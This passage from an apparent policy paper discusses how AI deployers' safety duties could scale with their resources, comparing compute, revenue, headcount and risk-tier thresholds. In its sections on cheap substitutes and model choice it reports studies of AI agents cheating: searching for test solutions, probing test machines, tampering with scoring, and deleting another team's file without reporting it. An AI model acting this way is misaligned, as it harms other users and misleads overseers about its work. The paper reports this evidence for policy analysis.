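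In the draft, the regulator shows that a measure is worthwhile by listing it, and the deployer has to prove its own costs and means. A complainant who wants an unlisted measure would only have to suggest one whose cost does not plainly exceed its benefit, which is Calabresi's rule from *Borkowski*.

A small deployer often knows little about the model inside the product it bought, so it would be unfair to make it prove technical facts that only the vendor knows. The deployer should only have to show that it asked the vendor and got no useful answer. The regulator can then ask the vendor.

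The Justice Department worried about the paperwork needed to support its website defence, and requiring written reasons from AI deployers raises the same concern. A two-page form would help, especially if the vendor has already filled in the part about its product. Hacker and Holweg favour a similar compromise for small firms that modify AI models, with simpler compliance options but no reduction in liability.

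Publishing the forms would let applicants and competitors see which firms decline which measures, but it would also expose the accounts of private companies. Raman and colleagues, writing about other disclosures by deployers, suggest sharing sensitive information only with auditors and agencies. By the same logic, the deployer could publish the measures it declined and give its accounts only to the regulator.

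### When the best measure costs too much

A deployer that cannot afford the audit must still take the most useful measure it can afford. For instance, a firm that uses a program to rank job applicants might have a manager read every tenth rejected application, then compare the manager's judgement with the program's ranking.

Some substitutes, such as adding a sentence or two to a model's instructions, cost a deployer almost nothing and still do a good deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether 22 AI models would cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Without any warning, the models' tendency to cheat was 33.0%. It fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure.

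Despite the average result, eight models still passed by cheating even under the strictest instructions, and in four cases the instructions increased cheating. The models also moved from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. A deployer should therefore have to test a cheap substitute on its own system before the substitute counts as a next-best measure.

Human review needs the same caution. New York City's law on hiring algorithms exempted tools that operate under human oversight, but Raman and colleagues note research showing that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. Review adds nothing if the recruiter follows the system's ranking every time. The regulator could ask how often reviewers disagree with the system, and refuse to count human review where they almost never do.

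### Reviewing the excuse

Because the worksheet uses percentages, a firm's duties grow with its revenue. When the 12-person firm's revenue rises from $2 million to $3 million, the audit falls within the firm's ceiling and becomes compulsory. No large set of duties begins at a particular headcount, although each measure still becomes compulsory at a particular level of revenue.

The yearly review should update the price of AI checks as well as the firm's accounts, because the checks may get cheaper quickly. Black and colleagues expect that techniques now too expensive for small companies may soon be affordable. Basing duties on average revenue over three years would stop a firm from gaining and losing them with every good or bad year. A start-up with no revenue history would need another measure, such as the money it has raised. Otherwise, it could have tens of millions of dollars in the bank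 and almost no obligations.

### Who enforces it

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that lawmakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency has the authority, skill and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the consequences will deter violations. They add that the certainty of punishment deters much more than its severity, which favours spending money on checking compliance over raising the maximum fine.

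Lawsuits by injured people need no agency, but they come late and reach only deployers that someone has found out about. A single AI regulator would develop expertise and treat everyone alike, but it would know little about dentistry or lending. Sector regulators know their industries and already have inspectors. However, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, several agencies can produce conflicting rules and leave some products uncovered. The draft uses sector regulators, though it would work better if one body wrote the worksheet and the ceilings for all of them.

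With signed worksheets, a regulator could check compliance by sampling, which would need only a small staff. Even if all of the roughly 800,000 American businesses that use AI had a covered system, which is certainly an overestimate, checking one worksheet in a hundred at four hours each would take 32,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time staff. The regulator would still need to find firms that file nothing. It could require vendors of covered products to hand over customer lists, though vendors would no doubt resist.

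### Dividing the cost between developer and deployer

The worksheet measures what a deployer can afford, but the deployer may not be the right party to pay. Curl and Rozenshtein start from the accident law principle that places responsibility on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, but show that it doesn't always give a clear answer. If someone relies on false medical information from an AI product, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the product could have added safeguards, and the user could have checked the information.

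Teichmann divides duties according to who controls the risk, who can foresee it, who benefits, and who can deal with it. These criteria mostly lead to the same answer. The developer controls how the model is trained and tested. The deployer controls who uses it, for what, and whether a person can step in.

People with opposite views of regulation accept this division up to a point. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, argues that companies further down the chain are better placed to assess risks that depend on context, and that developers should give them the information they need to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, emphasises the information that only the developers of the most powerful models have, including design choices, training data and test results. In its model bill on product liability, it also objects that these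 developers use contracts to disclaim liability and pass it to their customers. In a companion bill on strict liability, it adds that those customers have limited ability to test the models.

A workable rule is that the developer pays for any check that would give the same result at every customer, and the deployer pays for checks whose results depend on its own staff, data or settings. Hacker and Holweg propose this split for testing. The developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks, and whoever adapts it tests the adapted version in the setting where it will be used. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can rerun a harmful case on it. If the base model handles the case well, the adaptation is probably at fault.

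Under this rule, the vendor of a hiring program would commission one audit for all its customers and recover the cost through its prices. Each deployer's worksheet would then contain only local checks, such as whether its job descriptions cause errors in the program. Small firms would benefit most, because repeated costs burden them most.

The draft would need two more provisions to make this work:

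- A contract could not move a developer's listed measures onto a deployer. The parties could still agree on a price.
- If a vendor refuses to provide results or access, the deployer would have to report the refusal and consider a competitor. It could not use the refusal as a hardship.

Joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party, would give developers another reason to help. It would matter most when the deployer has too few assets to pay, like the clinic that would rather risk bankruptcy than check its dosing program. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest it for harms that are wrong in any context, such as the generation of child abuse images. Extending it to a clinic's mistakes is more doubtful, because developers would have to pay for misuse they could not see and might refuse to sell to small clinics.

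Free models complicate a duty scaled to resources. Teichmann explains that the EU relaxes some duties for developers who release a model openly, because they give up control over its use, and that the burden moves to whoever deploys it. A small firm that downloads a model to save money may therefore have more to check than one that pays for a finished product.

### Choosing a safer model

The cheapest safety measure may be to buy a different model. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work.

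*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

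| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The three Google models also differ widely, so a firm could cut the rate sharply without changing suppliers. If the rates carried over to everyday work, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a month would cheat on about 8 of them with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They probably would not carry over exactly, since Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to detect cheating, and ordinary tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat.

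On the worksheet, the cost of using a safer model is the difference in price plus the cost of switching. Suppose an insurance broker's AI agent handles 20,000 tasks a year, and each task costs 20 cents with its present model and 65 cents with a safer one (these prices are invented). The broker would pay $9,000 more a year, plus perhaps $3,000 once to test the new model. A part-time employee to check the agent's work might cost $35,000 a year. The regulator should therefore put model choice near the top of its list, and a deployer should have to consider it before claiming that it can't afford checking.

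The safer model will not always be practical. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that openly released models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. A clinic might choose one of these models so that patient records never leave its own computers. It would have to weigh a risk to privacy against a risk of cheating, and might sensibly keep the open model and spend the money on supervision.

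A low cheating rate is also weak evidence that a model ranks job applicants fairly or calculates doses correctly. The rates depend on the test, so a deployer should compare models only on the same test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses an automated monitor to look for models that break a task's rules or go beyond its scope, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Writing one company's test into law would also encourage developers to train for that test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which helps, but a requirement to consult more than one source would be safer.

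### How the duty could fail

Most of the predictable ways to evade the duty leave traces that an inspector could find.

| What goes wrong | Sign of it | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company: a group puts the system in a subsidiary with little money | The subsidiary has few staff or assets, while the parent chose the system or uses its results | Count the whole group's revenue |
| Zero safety budget: managers decline measures because nobody budgeted for them | The reasons cite a budget line, and spending on AI rises while the safety line stays flat | Ignore internal budgets |
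| Inflated estimate | There is only one quotation, it is far above what similar firms paid, or it drops when someone questions it | Deployer must prove the cost |
| Deployment before asking about cost | The contract predates the first question about audits, and has no clause on access | Leave out avoidable costs |
| Human review in name only | Reviewers almost never disagree with the system | Do not count it as a next-best measure |
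| Permanent hardship | The firm declines the same measure every year while it adds new systems | End each excuse after 12 months |

Inflated cost estimates will probably be the hardest to police. Johns Hopkins's estimate for Searls's interpreters fell by half after she explained what she needed, but an AI regulator may have nobody who can correct the deployer. The regulator could collect the prices that firms report on their worksheets and publish the usual range for each measure. A deployer whose quote was well above the range would then have to explain why.

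Published ceilings could distort audit quotations. An auditor who knows that a client has revenue of $5 million also knows that the client must buy any listed audit costing up to $50,000, and may charge $49,000 for work worth $20,000. A deployer that wants to avoid an audit would prefer a quotation of $51,000, and a friendly auditor might write one. Quotations would therefore bunch just below or just above the ceiling. The price range would help with both problems, because the regulator could let a deployer use the middle of the range instead of its quotation, or require it to do so if the quotation looked suspicious.

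## Using fixed thresholds: compute, revenue and headcount

The draft duty makes each deployer compare the price of every listed measure with its own revenue. A fixed threshold is simpler, because a firm only has to check one figure against it. The main laws on the most capable AI models set the threshold in units of computation, and two American states add a revenue test.

### Counting operations

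Engineers call each arithmetic operation in training a floating-point operation, or FLOP. For large language models, a common approximation of the total, or training compute, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it reads in training. A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations.

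A developer can check its estimate of training compute against its hardware. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 35% of that speed in practice. In 100 days the chips would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $96 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run would pass 10^25 operations on the 17th day, and reaching 10^26 would take about 165 days and $160 million.

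Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has presumed that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* explains that this threshold only sets a default. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may add models below the threshold. The provider's chance to contest the presumption resembles an employer's chance to prove hardship, except that the provider argues about the model's risks rather than its own means.

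California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each of these "frontier developers" must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

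New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts both of California's figures, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and makes large developers share the cost of the state office that supervises them. The March amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

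| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Who owes the duties | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The two state laws may not last. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. A state duty on deployers might survive such a ban because it concerns the use of models rather than their development.

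### Why compute does not settle what a deployer owes

Training compute is a property of the model, and these laws use it to decide which developers to regulate. The multinational that ranks applicants with a program it bought has 40 times the revenue threshold in California's test, but SB 53 places no obligations on it because it has not trained a frontier model. In New York, too, companies that only use, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

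The word "deploy" in the two state laws can mislead readers, because both define it as making a frontier model available to a third party, which a developer does when it releases one. A dental practice that uses the model every day does not deploy it in that sense.

A deployer could become a developer by retraining a model, but few will do enough retraining to qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 500-billion-parameter model, that is 2 × 10^25 operations, or 33 days on 20,000 chips. SB 53 refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so it probably doesn't cover a bank that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model either.

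Lawmakers could still tie a deployer's duties to the compute that trained the model it uses. The U.S. Treasury already uses training compute to regulate people who don't train models. Its rule on American investment in Chinese AI bans some deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others involving systems trained with more than 10^23.

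A compute threshold would sort deployers badly. A florist who writes newsletters with a leading chatbot might owe the duty because training the chatbot took a vast amount of computation. A lender that rejects borrowers with a simple statistical formula would owe nothing, because a laptop can fit that formula in minutes. Rejected borrowers need the same protection however much computation went into training the system.

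The developer's duties can still help a deployer indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it, and a deployer needs both for its worksheet.

### The case for a compute threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the original case that compute was the most suitable metric for a first filter, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks and outsiders can verify it. A developer can also work out before training starts whether a run will pass 10^26 operations, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model.

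The proposal does not use compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer takes. A model that passes the threshold comes to the regulator's attention, and evaluations of that model then show which measures it needs.

California's legislature values the same features. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the result.

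A compute threshold also costs little for the companies it excludes. Few companies can spend $160 million on a training run, so nearly every firm knows without legal advice that the law does not apply to it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute as a metric but accept the need for a clear line, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. An undue hardship test is that kind of test, and a vague duty on thousands of deployers would create uncertainty for far more companies than one on a few dozen developers.

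### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also thought policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

The clearest difficulty with a fixed compute threshold is that training becomes more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls: it halves about every eight months, or shrinks by a factor of about three or four each year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute after 20 to 27 months. A model that performs as well as one SB 53 covered when it became law in September 2025 might fall below the law's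 compute threshold by the end of 2027.

Researchers correct for this with "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If better methods make each operation three times as productive, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. That would exceed California's threshold, but the law counts raw operations.

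Effective compute would be hard to write into law because estimates of how fast training efficiency improves differ. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year, well below the other estimates. The experiment used only public methods and a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold. But it shows that much of the gain can come from choosing better text, which a count of operations does not measure.

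*Distillation* raises a similar problem. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model gains much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computing operations. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the final definition has no such clause.

The three thresholds also leave out run-time compute, which is the part of the computation that a deployer may control, for instance by choosing a higher reasoning setting. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their ability depends partly on how much compute they use each time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that capabilities made a one-off jump when these models arrived and then improved two to three times faster than before. However, another of its measures, an index of programming tasks that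 allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch could not isolate the effect of run-time compute because developers were also using more reinforcement learning by then.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will train models only up to a compute threshold to avoid regulation, and so release them with more mistakes than they would make with further training.

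It is unclear whether an updated compute threshold should be higher or lower. SB 53 is meant to follow the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, which would require raising the threshold as leading developers use more compute. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it takes less compute to train, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the compute used to train newly released models, which would help the law follow the frontier but would not address this second concern. The legislature seems to have noticed the tension, since it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

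### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Some leading developers now propose a different measure. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers call its error on text it has not seen its loss or, in another form, its perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers on this metric and using it in shared safety standards. He also published the company's own measurements.

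Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed those figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

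If better methods caused the change, a threshold set in operations could go out of date much sooner than the earlier efficiency estimates imply. But the analysis plots loss against each model's release date, so it cannot separate better methods from larger training runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. Such a catch-up would not continue at the same pace. The steep stretch also covers less than a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

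Loss also misses capability gained after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that, on OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The progress came from later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic. SB 53 and the RAISE Act at least count the operations in those later stages. Loss, like compute, is a property of the model, so it would be no more useful to a deployer's regulator.

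### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of individual models. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, possibly $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that many risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it secures its models and what it lets them do internally before release.

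A spending test would count what a company spends on distillation and clever data selection, and a developer could not escape it by keeping each training run just under a limit. But it would miss a cheap, dangerous model from a small laboratory. California's governor raised a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models could be as risky as large ones.

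SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly follow this approach, since a developer's revenue determines the extent of its duties once its model has passed the compute threshold. But revenue is a weak measure of what a young AI company can afford. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion and earns $50 million a year would avoid the heavier duties under both laws, although it could easily pay for them. A test based on spending would apply those duties to it.

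Company-based regulation in this form still reaches only developers, since a hospital group may rely on AI in every ward and spend nothing on AI research. But every organisation has revenue and a headcount, so a cutoff based on either can bind deployers directly, as the ADA's 15-employee rule binds employers. Colorado's 2024 AI law, since replaced, exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, and the EU gives small firms some relief.

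### The fiftieth employee in France

A cutoff gives firms near it a reason to stay small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. Firms that reach that size have had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for large lay-offs.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) studies French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most economies, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France had far more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, and too few just above. The size of this excess and shortfall shows how much growth firms will give up to avoid the rules that start at 50 employees. The paper fits a model in which better managers run larger firms, and uses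 it to estimate what the rules cost.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that French labour rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost those firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust downwards, and 1.3% if they could. Workers lost most, through lower wages or lost jobs, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without having to follow the rules.

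For a firm with 50 staff earning an average of €40,000 a year, 2.3% of annual payroll is €46,000. The hiring-program audit has a comparable price, so making one such audit compulsory at 50 employees could plausibly affect whether a firm hires.

*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) interprets the same bulge differently, modelling the rules mainly as a one-off cost of crossing the threshold. It estimates that cost at about one employee's yearly salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%. On these estimates, the same firm would pay roughly €40,000 once and then €800 a year, and removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The clustering is therefore much better established than its cost to the economy, which depends heavily on the model.

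Some of the clustering may also be due to misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu (2022) compared French data sources and concluded that firms near the threshold under-report their size. A regulator would lose coverage of those firms whether they stayed small or only reported that they had. The estimates also measure what the rules cost without valuing what workers gain from a safety committee, so they cannot show that France would be better off without the rules.

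Since 2020, France has softened the effect of many of its headcount rules by applying them only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. A single busy year therefore no longer triggers these rules, but five years is too long a delay for an AI duty, because a firm might replace its AI system several times before the duty began.

### Applying cutoffs to deployers

Headcount is an especially weak threshold for AI deployers. A firm that replaces half its staff with AI agents could become exempt just as the need for a duty grows. The 12-person recruitment agency that screens 50,000 applicants would be exempt under almost any headcount cutoff. Revenue tracks the agency's reach a little better, and the number of people its system affects would track it better still.

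A revenue cutoff is easy to apply, but it imposes every obligation at once. Suppose a regulator lists four measures, which cost $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 a year. It could require all four from any firm with revenue of $3 million or more, or it could use the draft duty's 1% ceiling, under which each measure becomes compulsory when it costs no more than 1% of a firm's revenue.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Yearly cost with one cutoff at $3 million | Yearly cost with a 1% ceiling per measure |
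|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1.5 million | $0 | $10,000 |
| $2.9 million | $0 | $30,000 |
| $3.0 million | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| $4.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A firm that keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit would earn $10,000 more by growing from $2.9 million to $3 million. Under the cutoff, that growth would cost it $100,000 a year, and it would need another $1 million in sales to make up for it. Under the ceiling, the growth would cost $30,000, and it would need $300,000 in sales to make up for it.

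The ceiling therefore reduces the incentive to stay small without removing it, and firms could now cluster at four points instead of one. Drafters could smooth each step by having a firm just above it pay only part of the cost for the first year or two, with the vendor or a public fund covering the rest. A firm in its first year above $3 million would then owe $10,000 of the $30,000 audit, an amount its extra sales would cover. The draft's floor already avoids this problem for measures that protect against deaths, because a firm cannot escape them by staying small.

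## Using risk tiers

A risk tier depends on what someone does with AI, whereas training compute, revenue and headcount describe a model or a company. Under the EU's AI Act, a print shop that ranks job applicants with a program is using a high-risk system and must meet the fixed set of duties for that category. If the shop also writes its newsletter with a chatbot, that use carries almost no duties.

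When lawmakers set risk tiers, they weigh the possible harm once, so each firm doesn't have to. A shop owner can check in a few minutes whether an annex lists recruitment, without showing anyone her accounts. But the tier doesn't depend on how many people a system affects. A print shop that ranks 60 applicants a year has the same duties as a recruitment agency that ranks 50,000.

### What the EU requires of deployers

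*Article 26* of the EU AI Act lists the main duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment. The table sorts the duties by who owes them.

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and stop using it and report if it becomes dangerous | Every deployer of a high-risk system |
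| Make sure that input data are relevant and representative | Deployers that control the data |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployers that control the logs |
| Tell workers and their representatives beforehand | Employers that use the system at work |
| Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them | Deployers of listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
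| Check that the system is on the EU's register | Public authorities |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance |

None of these duties depends on a deployer's headcount or revenue. However, deployers must take "appropriate" measures and remain free to organise their own resources for oversight, so a regulator could accept a simpler arrangement from the print shop than from a bank. Still, Article 26 does not list size or cost as factors to consider, whereas the American rule on securing patient records does.

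The impact assessment shows how little risk tiers depend on a deployer's resources. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, and how the system could harm them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, and send the results to the regulator.

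According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6*, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out this assessment for all the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private school with 12 staff that uses a program to choose its pupils would therefore probably have to write an assessment, while a multinational that ranks job applicants would not. The distinction has a rationale, since people often depend on a public service and cannot easily go elsewhere, but here it puts more work on the organisation with less money. The school can reduce that work by relying on the provider's existing assessment of a similar case.

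A small firm may also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of the new system. A shop that sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore be required to have technical documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product), which it would not need if it bought a finished hiring program.

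### The 2026 amendments

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before most of its high-risk duties took effect. The duties for listed uses such as hiring will now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will begin on 2 August 2028. Deployers do not yet owe the duties in Articles 26 and 27, which are in the postponed chapter. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The largest companies received the same extra time as the smallest, as with the American deadlines for accessible websites.

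For systems already on the market, the Act will apply to "operators", including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after the starting date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that keeps using an unaltered hiring program from 2027 may therefore never have to meet the duties in Article 26. The Act's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a firm that buys the program in 2029 might benefit too. Vendors that update their products often will lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

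The European Union also gave "small mid-caps" relief that had mostly been for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines small mid-caps as companies that have outgrown the SME category but employ fewer than 750 people and have either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in total assets. Nearly 38,000 companies qualify, according to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency.

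| Change in 2026 | Who benefits | Providers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | Yes | No |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Providers of any size, especially SMEs and small mid-caps | Yes | No |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | SMEs without partner or linked companies | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Small mid-caps, as SMEs already did | Yes | Yes |
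| Lighter duty to train staff in AI | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Questionnaire that may cross-refer to a data protection assessment | Deployers that owe an impact assessment | No | Yes |

Most of the relief that depends on size is for providers. A small provider may run a simpler quality management system, but it must "in any event" respect the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. The condition about linked companies works like the draft duty's rule on counting a whole group's revenue.

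A deployer's size mainly affects the fine it faces. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME or a small mid-cap. A company with 749 employees and a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million, but with one more employee it would risk up to €15 million. British courts took a similar approach to the engineering company Howe, whose finances reduced its fine but not the care it owed.

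The Commission created the small mid-cap category because companies faced a sharp increase in obligations at 250 employees. Extending the relief only moves that increase to 750 employees. In June 2026 the EU's institutions provisionally agreed to raise the limits to 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026). But the AI Act's definition refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, so the higher limits would apply under the Act only if the EU changed the Act or the recommendation.

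The change to the Act's training duty helps small firms in a different way, by relaxing the duty for every company. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The preamble justifies the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises. A duty that depended on a company's means could have eased that burden without relaxing the requirement for large companies.

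### Colorado's first law

Colorado also began with a high-risk tier. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. A deployer that followed the law's specific provisions benefited from a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. This combined a standard with a checklist, so firms could gain some certainty by completing the paperwork.

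Small deployers did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment of their own or a public statement about their systems. According to HR Dive, the exemption required a deployer to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, not to train the system on its own data, and to make an impact assessment available to consumers. The developer would normally have written that assessment. Exempt deployers still had the underlying duty of reasonable care.

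These conditions suited a finished product better than a general-purpose one. The exemption applied only if the deployer used the system for purposes the developer had disclosed. The developer of a hiring program can easily list and assess its purposes, but the developer of a chatbot cannot do that for every business that might adapt it.

The law never took effect. Some legislators wanted a much larger exemption. One bill before the Colorado General Assembly would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue, as well as local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents. The 12-person recruitment agency would have been exempt whatever its revenue. Another bill, *SB25-318* (2025), would also have widened the headcount exemption.

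### The law that replaced it

In the end the legislature chose a shorter list of duties for everyone. A working group published a proposal on March 17, 2026. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, and the House passed it eight days later (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law imposes no general duty of reasonable care and requires no yearly impact assessment (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

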